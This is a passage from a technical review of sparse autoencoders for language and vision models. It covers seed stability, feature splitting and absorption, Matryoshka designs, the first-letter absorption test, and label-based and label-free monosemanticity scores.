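Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a *meta-autoencoder*, a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. It used 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four meta-latents per direction on average and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

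One of the original latents responded to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents had descriptions such as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, words starting with R, Ireland, and sports leagues. Both latents look monosemantic if the feature list consists of people and sports, but polysemantic if it consists of the meta-latents' descriptions, since being German has little to do with starting with an E.

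Language models wrote the descriptions, so Leask and colleagues checked whether the descriptions were informative. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for a latent, and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The latents of a large dictionary are therefore approximately mixtures of latents from a smaller one.

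Shi and colleagues point out that this method decomposes the dictionary's weights without testing activations or interventions. The decomposition shows that the direction for Einstein is partly a sum of other directions, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those parts separately. An experimenter could test this by removing the "German" part from the Einstein direction and checking whether the model becomes less likely to mention Germany but still writes about physics.

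The decomposition is also consistent with the first reading of splitting. Suppose GPT-2 has a separate feature for each famous physicist and stores these features along similar directions. A meta-autoencoder would need fewer latents if it learned the direction these features share, which someone would then label "scientists". The 45 per cent of variance that the meta-autoencoder doesn't explain may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. If so, a list of only the meta-latents would be incomplete.

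The days of the week raise the same problem. In the comments on their post, Bussmann and Leask reported that a single latent for days of the week in the smallest dictionary split into latents for individual days in the dictionary of 49,152. The original direction was close to the average of the directions for the days. This would happen if the small dictionary averaged seven true features, but also if each day's direction combined a shared "weekday" part with a part specific to that day.

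Another case from GPT-2 small, which Shi and colleagues summarise, is harder to fit to the first reading. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The position of the names in these sentences has only two possible values, but the autoencoder spread this attribute over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts, the sets mostly didn't overlap, and nobody could see what the prompts in a set had in common.

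If ten latents equally divide the prompts with one name order, each latent's mean activation over all those prompts is a tenth of its activation when it fires. A judge with a moderate threshold could then conclude that no latent responds to name order. The network might use these odd groups of prompts, but Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the latents play distinct causal roles. The example with two planted features and 1,000 latents shows that the loss alone can produce such groups.

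### Changing only the seed

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. An autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries with different seeds and found that 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine above 0.7. This is strong agreement, since random directions in a space as large as GPT-2's usually have cosines close to zero.

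In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. Only the starting weights differed between runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own direction was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other 95 dictionaries.

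The average hides two groups. About 52 per cent of latents were *stable*, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs. Almost 10 per cent were *unstable* and reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The shares depended on the autoencoder's design:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
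| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. Leask and colleagues used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty for their dictionaries, the most stable design here. This may account for much of the difference between 94 and 75 per cent. That design also explained the least variance, so a dictionary that changes less between runs may leave out more of the network's activity.

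Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent but didn't eliminate it, even after 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes).

The share of stable latents also depends on the network. It collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written descriptions of these latents could still score well, so a convincing description is weaker evidence than reappearance across seeds. The stable latents evidently reflect something in the trained model's activations, but every run could make the same mistake, such as absorption, which lowers the loss whatever the seed.

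Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. According to automatic descriptions, 39 per cent of the unstable latents detected some "substring", compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but switching off the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

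### The same space divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied much the same part of the activation space, even though the individual directions didn't match, so an unstable latent isn't necessarily noise.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds three perpendicular directions, and another finds three directions with these coordinates along the first three:

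$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The new directions are also perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between any old direction and any new one is 0.67, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7. If a latent responds to a feature when the cosine between their directions is at least 0.5, each latent in either run responds to two of the three features found in the other. Someone who took one run's features as the feature list would therefore call every latent in the other run polysemantic, provided the features counted as unrelated.

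Sparsity often determines which set of directions is better. If only one of the first three features occurs at a time, the first set represents it with one latent, while the second requires two or more. The choice is undetermined only if several sets represent the data about equally well.

To test whether such ambiguity could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders recovered the plane more consistently than the directions inside it.

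In GPT-2, the shared space was large. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents took up 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of a random direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is expected. More tellingly, a subspace from one run captured another run's unstable directions nearly as well as that run's own subspace did. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent arises from an arbitrary choice of directions.

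They also built a dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. That training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

### What a matching direction leaves out

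These studies compare directions, but judgments of polysemanticity usually depend on what activates a latent. In the two-feature absorption proof, the S latent has the same direction with and without absorption, so the two versions have a cosine similarity of 1 even though one counts as polysemantic and the other as monosemantic.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, would yield approximately the same directions and the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. It notes that activations often differ between runs even when the directions look fairly stable.

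Latents with similar directions also tend to activate similarly. Leask and colleagues compared their dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, among pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the two latents activated. Directions are a reasonable shortcut for comparing whole dictionaries, but judging a single latent still requires looking at its activations.

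### Runs that begin alike

Agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have disagreed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, examined the archetypal autoencoder, whose inventors had reported unusually stable dictionaries. Each of its directions must be a weighted average of a fixed set of points, which are the centres of clusters of activations. In the original experiments, every run used the same cluster centres as its starting directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

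Brzozowski and Chung distinguish *stability*, where two runs agree at the end of training, from *stabilization*, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. When they gave archetypal autoencoders random starting directions, the average distance between two runs (one minus the cosine with the nearest direction) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK autoencoders reached 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

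They also compared the distance between runs at the end of training in a language model, Pythia-160m, and an image model, DINOv2:

| Autoencoder | Starting directions | Distance, language model | Distance, image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.170 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.112 | 0.068 |

When ordinary autoencoders started from the shared directions, their runs agreed even better than those of archetypal ones. Removing the constraint from the archetypal design gave the same figures, because that makes it an ordinary autoencoder with a shared start. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of the language model and one class of images, rabbits, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

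Measuring agreement by cosine similarity can also exaggerate it. Activations often lie close together and far from the origin, so any two of them point in similar directions from it. In Pythia-160m, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, but it fell to almost zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

Other studies of seeds also differ in what they vary. According to Brzozowski and Chung, two of them changed the starting weights but kept the order of the training data fixed, while the archetypal study kept the dictionary's starting weights fixed and changed the data order. Two studies disagree about whether TopK autoencoders are more or less stable than autoencoders with a sparsity penalty. The percentage of features that replicate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the runs.

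### Curved features

Some of this instability may arise because the network represents a continuous quantity, which an autoencoder can divide up in many ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. The activations for each concept lay on a smooth, curved shape, with similar values close together. This shape affects what the model does, because when they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of the "Thursday" cluster, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly.

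They describe two ways for an autoencoder to represent such a shape. In *capture*, a small group of latents spans the space that contains the shape, and the same latents fire for every value. Their activations work like coordinates, so no single latent has a simple meaning. In *tiling*, different latents cover different parts of the shape. For example, separate latents might cover cold, mild and hot temperatures.

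Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on one layer of Llama and found a result between compact capture and clean tiling, which they call dilution. The autoencoders needed many more latents to reconstruct a shape well than the shape has dimensions. The latents responded mostly to particular regions of the shape, but these regions overlapped. In an experiment with planted shapes, capture worked best at a moderate L0.

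The latents for years show how hard these cases are to judge. Some responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A latent that fires on 1904, 1914 and 1924 is monosemantic if the list of features includes "year ending in 4". It is polysemantic if the list has a separate entry for each year and the judge treats those entries as unrelated. If the list has a single entry for "year", the latent responds to only part of that feature.

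Unlike the days of the week, colours have no natural boundaries between them. Suppose an autoencoder covers a ring of hues with 12 latents of 30 degrees each, and another run shifts the boundaries by 15 degrees. Both divisions cover the ring equally well, but each latent shares only half its range with either of its nearest counterparts. If each latent's direction points to the middle of its range, the nearest directions have a cosine of 0.97, so comparing directions would suggest that every latent is stable.

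Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent divisions like these explain why different seeds produce different latents. They recommend interpreting groups of latents instead of single ones. To find the groups, they modelled which latents tend to fire together and which exclude each other. This method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The cosine between directions was much less useful. They warn that latents with mixed responses make the method unreliable.

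A group of features could be monosemantic when its members aren't, or the other way round. But the person judging still has to decide which features belong together. Temperature features, for example, could form their own group or be part of a larger weather group.

### Keeping coarse and fine latents together

*Matryoshka autoencoders* try to avoid having to choose between coarse and fine latents. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, they train several nested dictionaries at once. The experimenter chooses increasing sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, and the autoencoder must reconstruct each activation using only its first $m_1$ latents, then using its first $m_2$, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

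$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. Suppose a latent for animals is in the first group and one for dogs is in a later group. If the animal latent didn't activate on dogs, the first reconstruction would get worse, because it doesn't include the dog latent.

In the S example, suppose the S latent is alone in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the second. If the S latent switches off on "short", the first reconstruction misses $f_1 + f_2$ on 10 per cent of inputs, for an average error of 0.2. If it stays on, the reconstruction misses only $f_2$, for an average error of 0.1. Switching off would reduce an added sparsity penalty by about $0.06\lambda$, so staying on gives the lower loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

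According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka autoencoders have substantially less splitting and absorption than other designs. (They can still show hedging, as they did on artificial data.) A single dictionary can then contain both "animal" and "dog". With that dictionary as the feature list, a unit that fires on dogs responds to two features, so it counts as polysemantic unless a general feature and its special case are treated as related.

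Shi and colleagues reply that the nesting supplies the hierarchy in advance, so it doesn't show that the model uses one. The experimenter chooses the number and size of the groups. Changing $m_1$ from 500 to 5,000 could move "dog" into the same group as "animal" without changing the network. The loss also favors early latents that reduce error across all the data, which gives common features an advantage whether or not they have more specific versions.

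The latents of Matryoshka autoencoders still vary between runs. Martin-Linares and Ling looked for a stable set by training a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B seven times, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. From a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, 197 were kept in both of the last two rounds. But after each round, they copied the encoder weights of the selected latents into the next and froze them. The result therefore shows that these latents remained useful when carried over, but not that independent runs would have found them.

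## Tests against labels and scores of monosemanticity

Comparing dictionaries with one another cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. Finding such a mistake requires a list of features that doesn't come from the dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, which are not in dispute, so they had a correct label for every token they tested.

### The first-letter test

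They ran the test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind published for the Gemma 2 models. The procedure is:

1. Give the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:".
2. Record the activation vector at the position of the word "dog".
3. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the words. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activation space and checks how far each vector extends along it.
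4. Find the latent whose encoder weights point most nearly in the probe's direction, and measure how well it detects the letter on the remaining words.

The probe shows how well a single direction can detect the letter, so it is a standard for judging the latents. None of the dictionaries matched the probe. As with planted features, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. These values are well below 200, and *Sparse but Wrong* found signs of blended latents in the same model below that level, so the two tests lead to different choices of dictionary. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z scored highest at the lowest L0 available.

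In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter.

Latent 1085 instead fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

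Chanin and colleagues then switched off one latent at a time and measured the model's margin for the correct letter, which they defined as that letter's logit (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered the margin by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a drop of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical other letter.

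They repeated the experiment after removing the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the probe. Switching off what remained had no significant effect. The model therefore uses the S component of "short" to name its first letter, even though no separate S latent in the dictionary is active on that word.

Reconstruction alone cannot show whether "short" is an S-word with something added or a category of its own. The ablation supports the first description, at least for prompts about spelling. In ordinary text, the model may make little use of the first letter of "short", so the two descriptions would be harder to tell apart.

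### What the top examples leave out

The most common way to judge a latent is to read the inputs that activate it most strongly. Latent 6510 would pass this test easily, because it fails by not firing on words it should, and those words never appear among its top examples.

In terms of precision $P$ and recall $R$, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If latent 6510 fired only on S-words, an F1 of 0.81 would mean it missed 32 per cent of them, but every example a judge looked at would still start with S. A latent with perfect recall and 68 per cent precision would have the same F1, and its top examples might also all start with S if it fired only weakly on other words.

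A judgment based on top examples would badly mislead someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for instance of deceptive text. A latent that fires only on S-words counts as monosemantic if the list of features contains "starts with S", but an accurate description of the latent might have to name many S-words on which it doesn't fire.

Top examples also depend on the dataset they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran large sets of sentences through BERT, an early Google language model, and read the ones that most activated particular neurons. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles in one dataset, but its top sentences among 58,645 from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset had nothing to do with song titles.

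Many neurons showed consistent patterns within each dataset, but the patterns differed from one dataset to another. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the study's four datasets. Someone who examined only one dataset could have called each of these neurons monosemantic, and someone who examined another could have agreed while thinking the neuron detects something else.

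Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to common text datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences possible in English. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. That reduces the dependence on the distribution of inputs, but it doesn't help with missed cases such as "short". To find those, someone has to search for words that should activate the latent.

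### Counting absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned the case of "short" into a general measure, the absorption rate. For each letter, they:

1. found the latents that detect it, starting with the best one and adding others as long as each raised the F1 score by more than 0.03;
2. collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired;
3. estimated the effect of switching off each latent that was active on those words, and counted a word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1 and its direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe;
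4. divided the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S-words, the S latents miss 300 of them, and 60 of those have one dominant replacement. The absorption rate is then 6 per cent, even though the latents miss 30 per cent of the words.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate rose with width and sparsity, though it varied widely between letters. They also found absorption in smaller sets of dictionaries that they trained on two other small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design that Gemma Scope uses.

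Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. They report that it makes little difference where the F1 threshold is set between 0.01 and 0.05, or the required lead in effect between 0.5 and 3. The cosine threshold is lenient. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so about one random direction in nine would pass it. Chanin and colleagues use it to rule out unrelated latents before running the ablations, which take more compute.

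The F1 threshold also separates absorption from splitting. In one dictionary, separate latents detect capital L and lower-case l. Using both raises the F1 score by about 0.08, so the test treats them as parts of a split. If a main S latent has perfect precision and 70 per cent recall, another precise latent that covers a further 5 per cent of S-words raises F1 by 0.034 and also counts as part of a split. A latent that covers only a further 1 per cent raises F1 by 0.007, and its words can count as absorbed. The boundary in this example is at about 4.4 per cent of S-words, although the dictionary does the same thing on either side of it.

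Chanin and colleagues regard splits like the one for L as fairly harmless, because an investigator can easily find both latents and use them together. Absorption is a problem because it may spread a letter over hundreds of word-specific latents, each of which seems unrelated to spelling.

The measure doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so switching off a latent at the word's position then has little effect, whether or not absorption has occurred. In earlier layers, the measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the letter information.

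A later version of the measure replaces the ablation with a calculation. For a latent with activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, it computes the latent's share of the activation vector's component along the probe direction $p$:

$$\frac{z_i \, (d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

This version works at every layer and can detect partial absorption, but unlike the version based on ablation, it doesn't show that the model uses the information. Dalili and Mahdavi count a case as full absorption when the main latents are off and another latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the component. A word can meet this condition without meeting the ablation one, so rates from the two versions aren't interchangeable. Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the test from letters to families of concepts.

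A low absorption rate also does not guarantee that a dictionary has a good latent for each letter. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder that learns hierarchies of features, uses the same test but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. A latent with perfect precision needs a recall above 25 per cent to qualify. If a dictionary divided S-words equally among five perfectly precise latents, none would qualify, although together they would detect the letter perfectly. The absorption rate would still be zero if each of the five counted as part of a split.

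Splitting lowers the scores of individual latents in the same way. If a feature splits into two equal parts, each latent has an F1 of 0.67. With five parts the F1 is 0.33, and with ten it is 0.18. Comparing a narrow and a wide dictionary by their best single latent would show a large drop in F1, even if neither dictionary had lost any information about the letter.

### Width and the source of the feature list

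Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran the absorption test alongside seven other measures on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They trained dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160m. As width increased, the measures moved in different directions:

| Measure | Source of the feature list | Change with width |
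|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes each latent | Improves |
| Loss recovered | None | Improves |
| Absorption | First letters | Worsens, only slightly for Matryoshka |
| Spurious correlation removal | Labelled attributes | Worsens for most designs, improves for Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing | Labelled concepts | Little difference |

Loss recovered measures how well the model performs on the rebuilt activations. In automated interpretability, a language model reads inputs that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then predicts, from the description alone, which of a new set of inputs will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

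Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, a classifier meant to recognise professions might rely partly on gender because the two were correlated in its training data. The experimenter switches off a few latents related to gender and measures how much the classifier improves at recognising professions. It improves substantially only if those latents contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

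The different sources of the feature lists largely explain the pattern. In automated interpretability, the list adapts to the dictionary. If a latent for S-words splits into latents for "short", "sand" and "sister", the language model writes three narrow descriptions, and each may be easier to apply than the original description. In the tests based on labels, the list stays the same, so each narrow latent matches "starts with S" less well than the broad latent did. The same dictionary can therefore look more monosemantic on one test than on another.

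Automated interpretability also tends to miss absorption. The test inputs are text that activates the latent and random text as a control. The random text rarely contains "short", so the description "words starting with S" can score well for latent 6510 despite the exception.

Sparsity produces a similar conflict. Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 often helped people interpret latents, while a high L0 reduced absorption. They recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise, but warn against combining the measures into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary.

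The decline with width may be partly due to how the comparison was set up. All the dictionaries trained on the same amount of text, and the widest ones might have benefited from more. The test of spurious correlations also switched off the same number of latents at every width, which is a smaller share of a large dictionary. But most designs still got worse with width when the experimenters varied that number. Matryoshka dictionaries reduce both splitting and absorption, and their better results suggest that these cause at least part of the decline.

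Scores also depend on the network. The Matryoshka design removed spurious correlations better than other designs in Gemma-2-2B, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160m. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents spelling, professions and demographic attributes less robustly. If so, some scores are low because the network lacks the labelled concept, and no autoencoder could fix that.

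Labels also cover very little of a dictionary. A test of 26 letters directly evaluates a few dozen of 65,000 latents and provides little evidence about the rest.

### Scores based on labelled concepts

Some researchers judge a whole layer by comparing the activations of all its units across a set of labels. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, began with a simple measure of overlap. They picked the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each label, then divided the number of units that appeared in every label's top 80 by the number that appeared in at least one.

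With four parts of speech as labels, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, about 18 per cent for a dictionary of 16,000 latents, and lower still for a dictionary of 65,000. An overlap of 18 per cent means that between 18 and 37 of each label's top 80 latents were in the top 80 for all four. Some of these shared latents might respond to one thing that words of all four kinds can have in common, such as position in a sentence, even though they look polysemantic when the labels are parts of speech.

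A longer list of labels can make the layer look less polysemantic on this measure. Adding a fifth label can't increase the number of units shared by every label or reduce the number that appear at least once, so the overlap falls or stays the same. If someone instead counted how many labels each unit responds to, a longer list could not lower the count. The number of labels may be one reason that the overlap among neurons was only about 9 per cent on DBpedia, an encyclopedia dataset with 14 categories.

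Fereidouni and colleagues considered overlap too coarse, because it ignores how strongly a unit responds to each label. They proposed a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different several probability distributions are. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activation on inputs with label $i$, let $M$ be the average of these distributions over all $k$ labels, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is

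$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every label and 1 if its activation always identifies the label. By a special rule, a unit also scores 1 if it is active for only one label. Averaging over all units gives the score for the layer:

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
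|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 of 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The dictionaries score higher than the neurons on every dataset, and the wider dictionary scores higher than the narrower one. (The wider one also has a lower L0, so width may not account for the whole difference.)

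A unit can score high and still respond to more than one label. For example, a unit whose activation is always 5 on nouns and always 2 on verbs scores 1 when these are the two labels, although it would respond to both at any threshold up to 2. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that a unit may still count as monosemantic if its activation values separate the concepts. A researcher who instead required the unit to respond to only one feature could reach the opposite verdict.

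The choice of labels can also reverse the ranking of two latents. Suppose a collection of text contains French legal text, other French text, English legal text and other English text in equal amounts. Each latent in the table is either fully on or off:

| Latent is on for | Score with labels "French, English" | Score with labels "legal, other" |
|---|---|---|
| All French text | 1 | 0 |
| All legal text | 0 | 1 |
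| French legal text only | 1 | 1 |

Of the first two latents, the one for French is better if the labels are languages and worse if they are subjects, although the latents themselves are the same in both cases. A score of 0 here means only that the latent's feature is unrelated to the labels. It doesn't show how many features the latent responds to.

The latent for French legal text benefits from the special rule because it is active for only one label on either list. Without the rule, it would score 0.56 on both lists. This favors dictionaries that split latents. If the latents are "French text" and "legal text", their average score with language labels is 0.5. If a wider dictionary replaces them with one latent for each of the four kinds of text, the average is 1. Splitting raises this score but lowers the F1 score of the best single latent for "French".

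Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether the score is useful in practice by suppressing one labelled concept at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy on that concept and on the others. Suppression was more selective in layers with higher separability, with a correlation of 0.77 for methods that partially reduced activations and 0.66 for one that set them to zero. This supports using the score to choose a dictionary for removing the labelled concepts. It is weaker evidence that the score measures monosemanticity in general, because the score and the test used the same labels.

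*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes another label-based score, the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses the change in a concept classifier's performance when latents are removed or added. If one latent contains all the dictionary's information about a concept, removing it should hurt the classifier's performance a lot, and adding others should help very little. A concept split across five latents would score poorly on both tests, even if each latent responded to one narrow thing.

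### Scores that need no labels

Labels are expensive, and most latents don't match any available label. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid them by borrowing another network's sense of which images are alike. Their MonoSemanticity score runs images through a separate network, the reference encoder, which turns each image $i$ into a vector $e_i$. A latent's score is the weighted average similarity of pairs of images:

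$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ depends on how strongly the two images activate the latent. If a latent fires only on pictures of bananas and the encoder gives those pictures similar vectors, the latent scores high.

The score depends heavily on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different images in three encoders. It was 0.07 for DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. It was 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP, which were both trained on images with text. A latent that fired on images at random would therefore score about 0.07 with DINOv3 and 0.52 with CLIP. When they scored the same autoencoders with all three encoders, CLIP always gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

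Subtracting each encoder's average would remove this difference in level, but the encoders could still differ in which images they place close together. One might place a drawing of a banana close to a photograph of a banana, while another might place it closer to other drawings. A latent for bananas would score higher with the first encoder, and a latent for drawings would score higher with the second.

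Pach and colleagues report very similar patterns with CLIP and with DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3. With both, wider dictionaries had more high-scoring latents. But their plots rank the latents by score separately for each encoder. Two such curves can have the same shape even if different latents are at the top, so the similar patterns show agreement about whole dictionaries but not about particular latents.

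Comparisons across types of data have the same difficulty. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports a score of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text at layer 15 of a model that handles both, and suggests that monosemantic concepts are harder to learn for images. The gap could also arise if the text vectors were more alike to begin with. Comparing each score with the average similarity of random images or random passages would help separate the two explanations.

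Filus and Pokuciński propose a score without a reference encoder. They describe each image by the set of latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its mean activation in the training data. For two images with active sets $B_i$ and $B_j$, the similarity is the number of latents they share divided by the number active on at least one:

$$J(B_i, B_j) = \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

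A latent's Tversky Monosemanticity Score, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity, is the average similarity of pairs of images that activate it, estimated from up to 1,000 random pairs. The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings will often be active together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent with several unrelated meanings will be active with a more varied set of latents.

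This makes the rest of the dictionary the feature list, so the score depends on how finely the dictionary divides things. Suppose two pictures of birds both activate latents for wings, beaks and feathers, while one also activates a latent for sky and the other a latent for trees. They share three of five active latents, for a similarity of 0.6. If the pictures and the network stayed the same but a coarser dictionary had one latent for birds instead of those three, the pictures would share one of three active latents, for a similarity of 0.33.

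The score is also biased towards dictionaries with few active latents per image. Two images in a latent's active set always share at least that latent. If each image has 10 active latents, their similarity is therefore at least 1/19 (about 0.05). If each has 64, the minimum is 1/127 (about 0.008). Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for TopK autoencoders with 10 active latents than for those with 32 or 64. The higher minimum may explain part of that difference.

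A more basic problem is that similarity between images is an imperfect sign that a latent has a single meaning. A latent for the colour red could fire on apples, fire engines and sunsets, and would score low because the images have little else in common. A latent that responded to both knives and forks could score high because they occur in the same scenes. Filus and Pokuciński expect the score to work best on natural photographs, where related things usually appear together. They recommend also checking how much the images' vectors vary.

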